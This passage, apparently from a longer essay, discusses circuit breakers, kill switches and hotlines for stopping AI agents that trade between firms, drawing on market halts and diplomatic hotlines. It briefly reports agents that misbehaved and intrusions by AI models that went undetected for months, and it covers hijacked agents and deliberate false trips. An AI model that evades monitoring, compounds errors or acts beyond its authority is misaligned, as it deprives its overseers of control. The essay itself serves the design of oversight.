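The method wouldn't help the timber merchant even if it worked perfectly, because a message that reserves 30 beams is harmless in itself. The harm comes from the number of orders and what happens to them afterwards, so something outside the model has to keep count.

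### What a breaker for agents needs

A circuit breaker has to act faster than the exchange it interrupts. If two agents take turns sending a message every five seconds and a person takes ten minutes to answer an alert, the agents exchange 120 messages in the meantime. The first halt therefore has to be automatic, and people can decide what happens next.

Noticing the problem often takes longer than stopping it. AISI took three days to notice its misbehaving agents but less than an hour to stop them. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) notes that one of the intrusions by Anthropic's models went undetected for months. It also quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent can make a mistake and then compound it with further actions based on it. A simple breaker could count attempts and make an agent ask for help after it has restarted a service three times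 without success.

The halt also has to reach every copy of the agent and everything the copies can still use. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which sent out a flood of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then sent out unwanted orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. With AI agents, a halt also has to cancel their credentials, such as the keys OpenAI's agents left behind, and quarantine the notes they have left.

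When two companies are involved, they need to agree beforehand who can stop what. The American market-wide halts work because every exchange has adopted the same rule. The merchant and the furniture maker could similarly agree in their contract that either firm may pause new orders between their agents for up to a day without giving a reason. Delivery dates would move back by the length of the pause, and timber already paid for would still go out. A pause would then also look less hostile, because both firms would know what it meant.

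Halting an agent halfway through a job can cause harm. If it has cancelled one lorry but not yet booked another, the customer is left without a delivery. Designers therefore need to define a safe state for the agent to stop in and decide in advance which actions people will undo. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60 per cent away from earlier prices. FOW reports that uncertainty about which trades would stand had made some firms less willing to trade during the crash.

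Stopping isn't always safe either. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross the dark junctions, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary taxis added to the traffic jams. Breakers that refer cases to people can fail in the same way if hundreds trip at once.

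### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington and be decoded and translated. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages are harder to misunderstand than an interpreted conversation, and they give the reader time to think.

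Governments can use a hotline to explain an act that looks threatening, although the hotline does not stop escalation by itself. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Schelling had recommended something similar for accidents. India and Pakistan arranged their ceasefire on 10 May 2025 in a call on the line between their senior army officers.

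A hotline only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may refuse to talk as a way of showing anger, just when a conversation would be most useful.

Stock exchanges combine a hotline with their circuit breakers. On all four days in March 2020 when the breakers halted trading, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent. The call stayed open until every share was trading again.

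Firms that use agents could do the same cheaply. Many companies already publish a contact for reporting security problems in a standard file on their websites, and they could add a number for someone with authority to stop their agents. Firms should check each other's numbers when they sign a contract, because a hijacked agent could supply a false one. But a hotline works only if the injured firm knows whom to call, and Hugging Face didn't know.

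### False alarms and deliberate trips

A breaker that rarely trips by mistake can still produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are even rarer. Suppose the merchant has 200 customers, the breaker checks each of them once a day, and one check in a thousand trips it by mistake. That makes 73 false alarms a year. If there is one real attack a year, only one trip in 74 is genuine.

Suppose the breaker raises 73 false alarms and catches one real attack a year. If each halt blocks the customer for a day, a false alarm costs £200 in lost trade and stopping the attack saves £2,000. The breaker then costs £14,600 a year in false alarms and saves £2,000. If it instead holds only new orders for 15 minutes while someone phones the customer, at a cost of £10 each time, the false alarms cost £730 a year. The breaker is then worthwhile even if it prevents only half of the £2,000 loss.

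A mild halt can trigger at a low threshold, but a severe one should be rare. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7 per cent, and stop it for the rest of the day only when the fall reaches 20 per cent.

Someone may also trip a breaker on purpose to stop useful work. When American regulators introduced halts for individual shares in 2010, some commenters worried that traders would trigger them deliberately to manipulate the market, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010). Tripping the market-wide breaker would be extremely expensive, because it requires driving down the S&P 500 by 7 per cent. Someone who has already hijacked the purchasing agent could trip the merchant's breaker for much less money, which would leave the furniture maker unable to order.

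The merchant can limit what such an attacker gains. The breaker should stop only new orders from the affected account, so that other customers can still buy, and the furniture maker should be able to order by phone in the meantime. The breaker should not send automatic fraud warnings to other merchants, because one false trip could then cut the furniture maker off from them too.

Before a wider halt, the merchant could require evidence that is hard to fake, such as money actually lost. But losses show up later than suspicious messages, so a halt based on them will come later. The best compromise is probably a quick, narrow halt based on messages and a slower, wider one that needs a person's approval.

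### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

AI companies already monitor their agents as they run, with circuit breakers that call in a person when thresholds are crossed, according to researchers at SIPRI. These systems mostly deal with one company's own agents. Staufer and colleagues' index of agents found several business products whose makers documented no way even to stop a running agent. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models would require them to accept a shutdown, but someone would still have to notice that a shutdown was needed.

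Governments have mostly regulated the ability to stop a single system. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. That rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. A California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. That commitment doesn't cover stopping an agent that is already placing orders.

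Since 2018, European financial rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges can also halt trading for every firm. AI agents that trade timber by email have no exchange between them, so no one can stop both sides.
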